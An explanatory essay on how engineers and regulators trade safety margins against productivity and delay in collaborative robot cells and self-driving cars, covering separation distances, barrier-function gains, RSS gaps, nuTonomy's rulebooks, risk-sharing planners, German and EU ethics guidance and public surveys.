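If the arm makes this movement 2,000 times a shift with somebody standing there, assuming 1.6 m/s instead of 0.8 m/s adds about 17 minutes of delay per shift.

How much a margin slows the robot also depends on how close people usually are. Adding 10 cm to the allowances lowers the permitted speed by 3 per cent when the person is 3 m away, 10 per cent at 1.5 m and 27 per cent at 1 m. A generous allowance therefore has little effect on speed in a cell that people rarely approach, but slows the arm considerably where they work beside it.

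Better equipment can let the robot move faster without changing any assumption about people. If the same robot reacted in 0.1 s and braked at 3.0 m/s², it could move at 1.21 m/s while the person was still assumed to walk at 1.6 m/s. That is faster than the old equipment would allow even if the integrator halved the assumed walking speed. An integrator under pressure to speed up a cell should price new brakes and sensors before questioning the assumed walking speed.

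The number of cars that pass in a lane each hour is 3,600 times their speed in m/s, divided by the gap plus the length of a car in metres. With 5 m cars at 20 m/s, a lane carries about 1,500 cars an hour at the 43 m gap calculated earlier under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), and about 2,500 at the 24 m gap.

Speed also affects how many cars a lane can carry. With the braking value behind the 43 m gap, the required gap is about 16 m at 10 m/s and 83 m at 30 m/s, so the lane carries about 1,700 cars an hour at the lower speed and 1,200 at the higher one. Slowing traffic from 30 to 10 m/s would let more cars through, but each journey would take three times as long. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2019) describes a similar trade-off on city streets, where lowering the limit from 50 to 30 km/h can leave a pedestrian mildly injured rather than killed, but adds 66 per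 cent to travel time.

These flows are upper limits, and a shorter gap may not increase the actual flow if something else is holding up traffic. *MIXSim* (2026) simulated a grid of streets with the automated cars' time gap set between 0.6 s and 3.0 s. The gap affected how fast a queue could clear a junction, but the flow through the network also depended on demand, routes, green-light time and room in the next street. The paper warns against treating these gaps as recommended settings because it did not model whether cars could keep them safely.

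Collisions reduce flow as well. *On the Robotic Uncertainty of Fully Autonomous Traffic* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) multiplies a lane's normal capacity by the share of time that no crash is blocking it. A shorter gap raises capacity but also makes crashes more likely, because sensors and brakes are never perfectly accurate. With the figures above, the 24 m gap scores higher unless crashes block the lane more than 40 per cent of the time, which is far more than any road authority would accept. The measure counts the blocked lane but not the harm to people in the cars, so it can't be the only basis for choosing a gap. Li and colleagues therefore also consider objectives that put safety first.

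### Moving the edge of a stop zone

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* reports a trade-off measured in working factories. Engineers at the Fraunhofer IPA, a research institute in Stuttgart, put a camera in each of two robot cells and recorded where people stood and walked over several shifts. A program then replayed the recordings against several possible stop zones and counted how often each would have stopped the robot.

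A large zone gives the robot more room to brake, so it can run faster, but people walk into the zone more often. A small zone causes fewer stops but requires the robot to run more slowly or brake harder. The program adds up the time lost to stops and to slow running, and recommends the zone with the lowest total.

Suppose each stop takes 15 seconds, and the smaller zone requires the robot to move more slowly, which loses 5 minutes an hour. Beside a busy aisle, the large zone might cause 40 stops an hour and the small one 8, so the large zone loses 10 minutes an hour in total and the small one 7. Beside a quiet aisle, the large zone might cause 10 stops an hour and the small one 2, so the large zone loses 2.5 minutes and the small one 5.5. Which zone loses less time therefore depends on how many people walk past, and nobody knows that when the cell is installed.

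The method reduced the safety distance in one of the cells from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, and productivity across the two cells rose by 9 per cent on average. For the robot in the table, the same reduction would lower the permitted speed from 0.89 to 0.67 m/s. A slower robot can still produce more if people interrupt it less. Two cells are a small sample, confidentiality agreements kept most of the data private, and the published results include no cost figures.

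Regardless of the camera data, every zone the method considers satisfies the separation formula with a person walking at 1.6 m/s, and a safety engineer reviews the recommendation before anyone changes the cell. If the camera miscounts people, the chosen zone will be less productive but still large enough for the robot's speed. The camera data describe how people moved around the old zone. People may walk closer to the robot once it stops for them less often, so the engineer should repeat the recording after the change.

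Despite this gain, the researchers found no customers beyond the two partner companies. Changing an approved cell requires a new risk assessment, and the partners were reluctant to do one. In a survey of German integrators cited in the paper, 66 per cent said safety data would help them assess risks, but only 32 per cent thought it worthwhile to reassess a cell already in operation. Many margins, whether too large or too small, probably stay as they are because changing them takes paperwork.

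### The trade-off inside a controller

The score in a control barrier function, h, is the room a machine has left before it breaks a rule. For Parma and colleagues, h is the closest predicted distance during braking, minus a minimum of 0.25 m. The controller checks every command against this condition:

rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

The gain γ (gamma) limits how quickly the robot may use up its remaining room. The less room is left, the more slowly h may fall. If a command would break the condition, the controller replaces it with the closest command that satisfies it.

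In the simplest case, the person stands still and h is the distance left above the minimum. The condition then limits the robot's approach speed to γ × h. The table shows a robot with a top speed of 1 m/s that starts 1 m above the minimum distance.

| Gain γ (per second) | Starts slowing with this much room left | Time until 10 cm is left | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 m | 2.3 s | 1 m/s² |
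| 2 | 0.50 m | 1.3 s | 2 m/s² |
| 4 | 0.25 m | 1.0 s | 4 m/s² |

All three settings keep the same minimum distance in theory. With half a metre left, the robot with a gain of 1 has slowed to 0.5 m/s, while the robot with a gain of 4 is still at full speed. If the person steps forward at that moment, the faster robot needs four times the distance to stop. A gain of 4 would also be too high for a robot that can brake at only 2.0 m/s², because it would start slowing too late to stay outside the minimum.

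Choosing the gain therefore means choosing how much time to give up for protection against surprises, even though it looks like a technical setting. Parma and colleagues chose theirs, 9.65, with an automated search that rewarded speed along the path and penalised tracking errors and safety violations. They could use such a high gain because their score already subtracts the distance needed to stop. Anyone judging a controller tuned this way should ask how much saved working time would offset one violation in the search. The risk assessment should record the gain beside the minimum distance.

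Parma and colleagues compared their controllers with the usual speed and separation rule in simulations lasting 15,000 s, using the same recorded human movements for each.

| Controller | Laps completed | Target points reached |
|---|---|---|
| Usual speed and separation rule | 41 | 100% |
| Barrier function, robot free to leave its path | 994 | 63% |
| Barrier function, robot kept near its path | 789 | 93% |

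The robot took about six minutes a lap under the usual rule, against 19 s under the version that kept it near its path. The gap is so large partly because the usual rule doesn't let the robot dodge, only slow down or stop until the person moves away. The comparison also changes several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the gain. The people were recorded, so they couldn't react to the robot as real colleagues would.

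The extra laps came with some risk. In a test on a real arm, the score sometimes fell below zero while the arm was still moving towards the person. The person had moved faster than predicted, and the arm couldn't reverse in time. Parma and colleagues suggest raising the 0.25 m minimum to allow for such errors, which would lose some of the extra speed. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the prediction is good enough and the motors can brake as hard as the guarantee requires.

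### Tuning a car's caution

RSS involves the same kind of choice. According to *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), the RSS parameters set the "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness", and developers can adjust them to each society's expectations. A single cautious setting for all conditions would be simpler to check, but Koopman and his colleagues wrote in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that a car that always kept the gap needed on an icy hill would probably find few customers.

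Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, tested a less cautious version of the formula on 6,146 episodes of motorway driving recorded in Shanghai, including 223 near-crashes. They replaced the formula's worst-case acceleration with the rear car's actual acceleration a moment earlier and added a small gap for stationary cars. In simulation, cars using the modified formula drove faster and closer together than cars using the original.

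For a car at a steady 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s², this change would shorten the gap from 43 m to 35 m, plus the small resting gap. A lane could then carry up to 1,800 cars an hour instead of 1,500.

In most of the near-crashes, the modified rule also did better than the human drivers. With one of the two controllers tested, the average shortest time to collision rose from 1.65 s to 4.08 s. This is good evidence that the modified rule outperforms drivers who nearly crashed, but it doesn't show that the modified rule is as safe as the original.

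Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for its RSS software, rejects a similar shortcut. A car's software could use its planned acceleration to justify a shorter gap, but nearby drivers don't know that plan and would judge the car too close under the shared rule. Intel's software therefore uses the same fixed values for every car. This makes less efficient use of the road than Hassanin and colleagues' version, but it makes it easier for other road users and crash investigators to work out what gap the car should have kept.

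Simulations can also make a short gap look safer than it is. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*, a 2026 paper on measuring car-following risk, made the simulated front car brake suddenly and recorded whether the car behind hit it. A pilot run with a standard driver model produced no collisions because the model keeps very large gaps by default. The experimenters had to add timid and aggressive drivers, including some who follow closely, to get useful results. Readers should check whether the simulated drivers were able to crash before accepting a finding that a smaller margin adds no risk.

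### Rules for making the trade

Suppose a worker has a 1 in 500 chance each year of breaking a hand in a robot cell, and a broken hand counts as a loss of €50,000. Moving a walkway would halve that chance and cost €300 a year. Slowing the robot would also halve it but cost €20,000 a year in lost output. Either measure would reduce the expected loss by €50 a year. Whether the employer should take either one depends on the decision rule.

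With a fixed floor, the integrator first meets a minimum safety requirement and then makes the cell as productive as possible without going below it. The zones based on camera records work this way. If the cell already keeps the required distance, the floor alone requires no further changes. If it doesn't, the integrator must correct it whatever the cost. Compliance is easy to check and doesn't require an estimate of how often people get hurt. However, this approach assumes that the committee chose a floor that suits the room, and it gives the integrator no reason to exceed the minimum, even when moving a walkway costs almost nothing.

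With a **weighted cost**, a program adds up danger and lost time, with a weight on each, and picks the option with the lowest total. If one second inside the minimum distance counts as 20 s of lost work, the program will allow that second whenever it saves 21 s. Weights are convenient when many settings interact, as in Parma and colleagues' search. But a large enough gain in output can justify any danger, and a programmer may set the weight while thinking of it as tuning.

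**Gross disproportion.** British employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal took this to mean that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. If "grossly" means more than ten times, the employer must move the walkway, which costs six times as much as it saves, but need not slow the robot, which costs 400 times as much. The law sets no fixed multiple, and the employer usually makes the first calculation. The test could also allow a serious danger to remain because removing it is expensive, so Britain's Health and Safety Executive adds an upper limit. It regards a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 as about the most that workers should face.

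Under cost-benefit analysis, injuries are given a price, and a measure is worth taking only if it saves more than it costs. Neither measure passes that test here. Governments already use such prices for roads. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.2 million in 2023, while the British figure is a little over £2 million, so the same safety measure could pass in one country and fail in the other. Pricing injuries makes the trade-off explicit and measures easier to compare, but it treats many small pains as equal to one serious injury if the totals match. It also doesn't account for whether the person who gets hurt receives any of the savings.

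The last two rules depend heavily on the chance of injury, which an integrator seldom knows because a new cell has no accident record. If the chance in the example were 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 500, each measure would save €1,250 a year. The walkway would pay for itself, but slowing the robot would cost 16 times what it saved.

For most robots, a fixed floor combined with the disproportion test is probably the best choice. The floor protects people even when nobody can estimate the risk, and the test identifies inexpensive improvements that the floor doesn't require. Monetary values and weights are more useful for comparing options that already meet the floor.

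### When more caution adds danger

If nothing else changes, a longer distance or a lower speed protects people better. In practice, people behave differently around a cautious machine, and stopping can itself be dangerous.

Other drivers may cut into the gap that a cautious car leaves. A 5 m car that enters the middle of a 43 m gap leaves 19 m in front of it and 19 m behind, and the automated car has to brake to restore its distance. Song (2026), in *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow*, models drivers who know that an automated car will always give way, and so cut in where they would not risk it with a human driver. In the model, these cut-ins cause braking that spreads backwards into traffic jams. The effect is worst when about 45 per cent of the cars are automated, because there are then many cautious cars and many drivers to exploit them. The modelled drivers can recognise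 automated cars and predict their behaviour perfectly, so the model probably exaggerates what happens today. The result still suggests that lengthening the gap may add less safety than the formula implies.

A sudden stop can also cause a crash. According to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, some automatic emergency brakes slow a car at 1.5 g, hard enough that the car behind may hit it. Manufacturers therefore set these systems to react very late, so that they almost never brake for an obstacle that isn't there, but this means they miss more real ones. Making them react earlier would produce more false stops. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose braking earlier but gently, with a limit on how fast the braking builds up. The estimate that this would prevent about 99 per cent of front-to-rear crashes comes from their own company, but the reasoning is sound. A larger margin helps more if the machine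 uses it to respond smoothly.

Driving slowly also causes problems. According to Li and colleagues, test vehicles that drive more slowly and leave longer gaps than the surrounding traffic become moving bottlenecks, which cause congestion and may endanger others. A car that stops altogether can block the road. In December 2025, a number of Waymo's self-driving taxis stopped in the street when a power cut switched off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dark junction as an all-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker, and that these requests piled up. One check takes a few seconds, but hundreds at once can delay an ambulance. Moving can also be more dangerous than stopping, as it was when a self-driving taxi dragged a pedestrian in the same city.

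In a crowd, a robot with a large margin may never move. If it must stay 1.9 m from people, it needs an empty circle of about 11 m², where about eleven people would be standing on a station concourse with one person per square metre. In *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause showed that better predictions of each pedestrian don't solve this, because in a dense crowd every path still looks blocked. Their planner instead assumes that people will make room for the robot, as they do for each other. This lets the robot move, but its safety then depends on people making room, which a child or someone looking at a phone may not do. A robot for crowded places therefore needs to be slow and light enough that touching someone does no harm.

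Robots can block each other in the same way. Zhang and colleagues had two arms carry blocks along crossing paths while virtual springs pushed them apart. The arms got stuck after 25 s and still hadn't finished after 150 s. The team solved this by letting one arm go first and ignore the other, while both continued to avoid people. That removed the delay by cutting the margin between machines, where a mistake would damage equipment rather than injure a person.

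Workers sometimes switch off protection that slows them down. A 2006 study for the German accident insurers estimated that people bypassed more than a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines, at least some of the time. Suppose a strict stop zone prevents 99 per cent of dangerous contacts while it is on, but workers disable it for 30 per cent of the shift. Over the whole shift, it prevents about 69 per cent. A smaller zone that prevents 95 per cent while it is on, and that workers disable for only 5 per cent of the shift, prevents about 90 per cent. Behrens and Pliske expect collaborative robots to reduce the temptation to bypass protection because they don't fence off the work area. That is plausible, but a robot that stops whenever somebody walks past could also tempt workers to disable its protection. A supervisor who finds a scanner taped over should fix it at once and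 find out how often it was stopping the line.

A manufacturer can cite cut-ins or bypassed guards to justify a small margin that mainly saves money, so it should show that larger margins cause this behavior and that a smaller one leads to fewer injuries.

### Who gets the time saved

The gains from the 9 per cent rise in productivity went to the two companies, at least at first. The companies might pass some on through higher wages or lower prices, but the calculation used to choose the zone included only lost cycle time, so its result would be the same whether or not workers received a share.

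Some of the added risk falls on passers-by, who gain nothing. The program is designed to reduce the stops they cause, so the zone it recommends is likely to shrink where they walk. In the cell with published distances, someone could walk 31 cm closer to the robot before it stopped. The separation formula still allows enough distance for someone moving at 1.6 m/s, but not for someone running, who would have had more room with the old zone.

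Larger margins don't protect everyone equally. When Zhang and colleagues strengthened the virtual springs that pushed their robot away from people's hands, the distance grew most for participants who moved cautiously. It grew less for those who moved quickly, who were presumably more likely to be hit. Only five people tried each setting, so this result is tentative.

On the road, the people who benefit from a smaller margin and the people it puts at risk overlap more. Shorter gaps between cars reduce queues for everyone, including the people in the car ahead, who would be hit if the following car's brakes were weaker than assumed. But a taxi company also earns money from each minute saved, and the driver in front never agreed to the gap. An employer or developer who wants a smaller margin can at least state how much time it saves, how much distance it gives up, who benefits and who bears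 the risk.

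## Deciding who bears the risk when rules conflict

Suppose a self-driving car is about to pass a cyclist while another car approaches in the opposite lane. The cyclist's handlebar and the side of the oncoming car will be 3.5 m apart, and the self-driving car is 2 m wide including its mirrors, which leaves 1.5 m to divide between the two gaps. If the cyclist gets 1 m, the cars pass half a metre apart, and any extra room for the cyclist reduces the gap between the cars by the same amount. The Highway Code advises British drivers to leave a cyclist at least 1.5 m at speeds up to 30 mph. That would leave no space between the cars, so a car that follows the advice has to wait behind the cyclist.

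Waiting delays the passengers, much as slowing a robot reduces a factory's output. Once the car pulls out, its software is trading one person's safety against another's.

### Small choices across a fleet

The trolley problem is a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Real drivers almost never face such a choice, but Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan argued in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (2019) that ordinary driving contains a statistical version of it. A crash is very unlikely in any one pass, but some crashes are almost certain over millions of passes, and the car's usual position in the lane affects who gets hurt. At one injury per million passes, a fleet that makes 100 million passes a year would have 100 injuries a year.

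A bull bar is a steel frame on the front of a car that protects the car but makes a collision worse for a pedestrian. Drivers who fit one don't choose whom it will injure, but the EU restricts bull bars because of the injuries they cause across all the cars with them. The same reasoning applies to software that drives every car in a fleet slightly closer to cyclists.

*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) describes a Google patent that weighs risks by multiplying the magnitude of each possible harm by its probability. Getting hit by an oncoming vehicle has a magnitude of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01 per cent, which gives a penalty of 2. A magnitude of 40,000 would raise the penalty to 4, and a car using it would accept that danger less often. The patent's figures are only examples, but any car that weighs risks this way needs a magnitude for each harm.

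Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that braking doesn't settle where a car should drive when nothing has gone wrong. They are responding to some engineers' view that a car should simply avoid crashes, and brake if it can't. Minimizing the chance of any crash also distributes risk among people, and it ignores how badly each person would be hurt.

In Streetsblog USA's *the false trolley problem at the heart of the autonomous vehicle debate* (2025), Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes objects on moral grounds to a car avoiding a cyclist by leaving its lane and hitting another car that was obeying the law. The people in that car had no part in the dilemma, and he doubts that anyone can presume they would be hurt less. This argument is strong against swerving in an emergency but weaker against a planned pass, where the cyclist and the oncoming driver are both obeying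 the law and any position in the lane exposes both to some risk. The article prefers a protected cycle lane, which removes the conflict, but a car's developer can't build one.

As with a new robot cell, there are rarely enough accident records to show how much ten centimetres changes anyone's risk, so developers usually have to rely on a model.

### Ranking the rules

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving car company nuTonomy decided which rule a car should break when it can't follow them all.

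Each rule in the rulebook is a formula that gives a possible outcome a score. Zero means full compliance, and a higher score means a worse violation. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the score might be the number of seconds the car spends above it. For harm to people, it might be the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. Grading violations matters because a car that has to break a rule should break it as little as possible.

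The developers then rank the rules in a partial order, which means they can leave some pairs unranked. The software treats plan A as at least as good as plan B only if, for every rule that A breaks more than B, A breaks some higher-ranked rule less than B. A plan that does worse on the highest-ranked rule therefore can't make up for it by doing better on lower-ranked rules.

Suppose one rule requires the car to pass the cyclist at a distance of 1.5 m, another requires it to stay 0.7 m from the oncoming car, and a third counts delay.

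| Plan | Shortfall beside the cyclist | Shortfall beside the oncoming car | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the cyclist | 0 | 0 | 20 s |
| Pass in the middle (0.75 m on each side) | 0.75 m | 0 | 0 |
| Pass wide (1.1 m from the cyclist, 0.4 m from the car) | 0.40 m | 0.30 m | 0 |

If both distance rules rank above delay, waiting beats either way of passing, because it is worse only on delay and better on the cyclist's rule. But the oncoming car may appear when the self-driving car is already alongside the cyclist and can no longer wait. In that case, if the two distance rules aren't ranked against each other, the rulebook doesn't choose between the passes. It selects the wide pass if the cyclist's rule ranks first and the middle pass if the oncoming car's rule does.

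nuTonomy's engineers tested a similar conflict with a stationary vehicle in the lane. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, their planner crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room. With the order reversed, it stayed in its lane and passed too close.

Another test made a collision unavoidable. The planner received false information that two vehicles had appeared about 12 m ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. Its vehicle was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at only 3.5 m/s². When all collisions counted equally, the vehicle swerved into the opposite lane, where more braking room would make the impact slower. When collisions that were its own fault counted more, it stayed in its lane, where the impact would be harder. Ranking fault first protects people who had no part in the danger, as Gerdes wants, but it can make the crash more severe. It also protects the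 company from liability, so a regulator should ask which of these reasons decided the order.

The scores must also measure the right thing. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) simulated a car behind a cyclist on a two-way road with dense oncoming traffic. A planner without ethical constraints started 3.2 s from a collision and steered to the side. Its path no longer crossed the cyclist's, so the calculated time to collision became infinite, and the planner immediately tried to squeeze past. A rulebook that scored only time to collision would have rated this maneuver as perfect. The planner with ethical constraints stayed behind the cyclist.

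Censi and colleagues also prove that developers can put two unranked rules in order, merge rules of equal rank or add a new rule at the bottom of a partially ordered rulebook without reversing any of its existing preferences. A regulator could therefore set the highest-priority rules and leave the rest to each manufacturer. nuTonomy's software had about 15 rules, and the engineers estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

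### Strict priority or a weighted sum

The alternative to ranking is a weighted sum, like the one that weighs danger against lost time in a robot cell. Suppose a metre of missing distance counts as much as a 60 s delay for one passenger. The wide pass is 0.7 m short in total, which counts as 42 s, and the middle pass counts as 45 s. With one passenger, waiting counts as only 20 s, so the car waits. With three passengers, waiting counts as 60 s, so the car passes wide. A full car would therefore squeeze past a cyclist whom a nearly empty one would wait behind, whereas under strict priority the number of passengers makes no difference.

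But strict priority can give absurd results when a violation is tiny. If the road is 1 cm too narrow, the car might follow the cyclist for ten kilometres, because no amount of delay outweighs the missing centimetre. The problem is worse if the highest rule is to minimise the chance of a collision. Almost any movement carries some chance, so the car would rarely set off. A developer can avoid this by choosing a threshold below which a shortfall or risk counts as zero, but somebody has to justify that threshold too.

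Most workable systems both rank rules and weight them. Even a rulebook can combine rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. nuTonomy's engineers did this for lane changes near a junction, where the weight on sharp turning changed the car's path. Anyone judging a rulebook therefore needs to see the weights as well as the order.

### Total risk, equal risk or the worst off

Ranking and weighting settle how rules combine, but the developer still has to decide what counts as a good division of risk. Suppose the car can pass the cyclist in two ways, with these risks of serious injury per million passes:

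| | Cyclist | Passenger | Total | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Plan B | 2.8 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 2.8 |

A designer who wants to minimise total injuries would choose plan A, while one who wants to protect the worst-off person would choose plan B. Over 100 million passes, plan A injures 400 cyclists and 100 passengers, and plan B injures 280 of each. Plan B therefore spares 120 cyclists but injures 180 more passengers than plan A.

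The argument for plan A is that 60 fewer people get hurt. The argument for plan B is that the passengers benefit from the trip and bring a heavy machine onto the road, while the cyclist endangers hardly anyone.

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that takes several such principles into account. The planner generates many possible paths for the next few seconds and uses a neural network to predict where other road users will go. For each path, it estimates each road user's risk by multiplying the probability of a collision with that person by the harm it would cause them.

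The harm estimate starts from how suddenly a collision would change a person's speed:

Δv = M/(m + M) × √(v² + u² − 2 × v × u × cos α)

- Δv is the change in speed of the road user in question.
- m and v are that road user's mass and speed.
- M and u are the mass and speed of the other party.
- α is the angle between their directions of travel.

If a 1,500 kg car at 15 m/s hits a cyclist riding ahead of it at 5 m/s, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 m/s and the car's by only 0.6 m/s. In a head-on crash between two such cars, both at 15 m/s, each car's speed changes by 15 m/s. The planner converts the change in speed into a probability of serious injury, using curves fitted to US crash records, with separate curves for people inside and outside vehicles. The calculation leaves out age and sex.

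The planner first sets aside any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, and uses such a path only if no better one exists. In one illustration, overtaking a group of cyclists exceeds the limit, so the car stays behind them. For the remaining paths, it calculates a cost from three main terms, each with its own weight:

- the average risk across all road users;
- the average difference in risk between pairs of road users;
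- the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, regardless of how likely it is.

It then adds costs for discomfort and lost time. The risk limit therefore works as a strict priority, with a weighted sum underneath.

For plan A, the average risk is 2.5 and the difference is 3. For plan B, they are 2.8 and 0. If the car passes at the same speed in both plans, the greatest possible harm is also the same, so the term meant to protect the worst off doesn't affect the choice. If the weights are equal and the plans take the same time and are equally comfortable, the other two terms add up to 5.5 for plan A and 2.8 for plan B, so the planner picks B. It would pick A only if the weight on equality were less than a tenth of the weight on average risk.

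The equality term can lead the planner to choose a plan that raises one person's risk without lowering anyone else's. Suppose plan C gives the cyclist and the passenger a risk of 4 each. With equal weights, its cost is 4, compared with 5.5 for plan A, so the planner would choose C even though it quadruples the passenger's risk and leaves the cyclist's unchanged. To prevent this in the example, the weight on equality must be less than half the weight on average risk. A rule that compared plans by their highest individual risk, and broke ties by the next highest, would rank A above C whatever the weights.

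The planner can also give less weight to a person's risk if that person is responsible for it. The risk to a pedestrian who runs into the road against the rules would count for less, but its weight would never fall to zero. Drivers of heavy vehicles always carry a little responsibility because of the danger their vehicles pose. Geisslinger and colleagues hope the reduction will discourage people from stepping out in front of cars they know will stop. They acknowledge that software can't tell a careless pedestrian from someone running for their life, which is a good reason to keep the reduction small.

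### Testing planners that share risk

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner, with its three terms weighted equally, in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes from Europe, the US and China. Some scenes came from recordings, and some were designed to be dangerous. They compared the planner with a selfish version, which minimised only its own car's risk, and a standard version, which ignored risk.

The researchers looked at the 100 highest risks in each group of road users, because most of the others were close to zero. The car faced about the same risk under the new planner as under the selfish version. Pedestrians and cyclists faced much less risk than under the selfish version, though still more than the car. But in the simulated crashes, they suffered about the same total harm under both versions, which the researchers attribute to the small number of crashes and to errors in estimating risk.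 The researchers also left the responsibility term out of the test because the simulated traffic never reacted to the car. These results are reasonable evidence that the planner shifts risk as calculated by its own model, but weak evidence that it would reduce injuries.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) reports critics' objections that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can work against each other. The paper adds that the planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. A self-driving car in another driver's blind spot may see that driver clearly, while the driver doesn't know the car is there and could turn into it.

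Their own planner estimates how well each road user can predict the car's next movement. They tested three versions on 683 simulated scenes. One used the car's own view of the risk, one used other road users' views, and one averaged the two. Compared with the first version, the averaging version raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The version that used only other road users' views did worst overall because it put so much risk on the car. At a merge, the averaging version took a narrow gap when other drivers could predict the car's movement well, and waited for a larger one when they couldn't.

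These percentages describe calculated risk rather than injuries. The researchers also had to set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because there are no good models yet of what drivers expect from a self-driving car.

In all these published examples, the people who built the planner also chose its priorities. nuTonomy's engineers ranked the rules in their tests, Geisslinger and colleagues weighted their principles equally, and Tolksdorf and colleagues weighted the two points of view equally. None of them claimed that priorities should be set this way for vehicles on the road. Censi and colleagues wrote that priorities affecting safety and liability should come from national or global regulation after public debate, rather than from engineers. Geisslinger and colleagues likewise left the final weights and the maximum acceptable risk to a "social consensus".

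### What Germany and the EU have said

Germany's transport ministry set up an ethics commission on automated driving, which reported in 2017. In its first two principles, the commission said that automated driving should improve safety for all road users, and that licensing it is justified only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving. For unavoidable accidents, the commission ruled out distinguishing between people by personal features such as age or sex, and offsetting one victim against another. It allowed general programming that reduces the number of injuries, but said that those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who aren't involved in creating them.

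Plan A is better if judged by the number of injuries. The ban on sacrificing uninvolved people might favour plan B, but a cyclist is taking part in traffic, so it isn't clear that the ban applies. The commission was also writing about accidents that are already unavoidable, whereas the choice between A and B comes up in every pass.

*How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) says the commission's report paved the way for Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving. The law requires accident-avoidance systems to put human life above other interests and forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics. In rulebook terms, these requirements form a partial order, with people above property and no ranking among people.

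An expert group advising the European Commission recommended in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy et al., 2020) that no category of road user should be at greater risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving. The recommendation applies separately to every new model or software update, so a company can't use one safe model to compensate for a dangerous one.

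Whether plan A or plan B meets this condition depends on the risks from human drivers. If they cause 6 injuries to cyclists and 2 to passengers per million passes, only plan A is acceptable, because plan B raises the passengers' risk to 2.8. If they cause 3.5 injuries to cyclists and 3 to passengers, only plan B is acceptable. The condition ensures that no group faces more risk than it does with human drivers, but it can also rule out the plan that best protects the worst-off group.

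The group also wanted automated vehicles to reduce existing inequalities. If cyclists suffer a disproportionate share of deaths for their time on the road, a regulator may require cars to slow down near them or give them more space, even if other road users get less. The cars must be able to detect cyclists reliably, and the total harm to any other group of road users must not rise above its current level. The group described this as correcting an inequality rather than valuing cyclists' lives more highly. It also said that comfort and efficiency don't justify breaking traffic rules, so a car couldn't cross a solid line merely to spare its passengers a wait behind a cyclist.

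Checking these conditions takes a great deal of data. Researchers would need about 37 million passes under each plan to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 4 and 2.8 cyclist injuries per million passes, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The expert group warned that conclusive injury statistics for automated vehicles may take decades. Until then, a regulator has to judge how risk is distributed mostly from near-misses and models.

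### Asking the public

Krügel and Uhl asked 1,807 people in Germany to position a self-driving car between two other road users. Each participant judged one of 29 situations, moving the car sideways in 99 steps. Participants learned that the middle position made a crash least likely and that a crash would kill everyone involved.

When one of the neighbouring cars had more passengers, people placed the self-driving car closer to the other one rather than in the middle. The effect was modest. Going from equal numbers to five passengers against one shifted the car by roughly nine steps. Participants gave up about as much safety when they imagined themselves inside the self-driving car. This is surprising, because earlier surveys on unavoidable crashes found that people approved of cars that minimise deaths but wanted their own car to protect them no matter what. Krügel and Uhl suggest that people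 are more generous when they have a good chance of surviving. People may also be more generous in a survey than they would be in a real car.

Participants gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one occupant, although the difference could have been due to chance when the car on the other side also had one occupant. Since every crash in the survey was fatal to all involved, cyclists being easier to injure doesn't easily explain the extra room. Participants moved closer to the cyclist when the car on the other side had more occupants, so a developer who followed their preferences would sometimes take space from a lone cyclist to protect a full car.

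Krügel and Uhl later studied almost 11,000 participants in eight countries. *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (2025) reports that preferences were strikingly similar across cultures, and that the vast majority in every country preferred a position other than the one that minimises the chance of a crash. This is good evidence against the argument that cars should be programmed only to avoid crashes because the public expects it.

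Turning such answers into a threshold is harder. In the German study, 56 per cent of the people who started failed at least one of two comprehension questions, and the researchers excluded them. The rest knew which position was safest and how deadly a crash would be, things a developer doesn't know on a real road.

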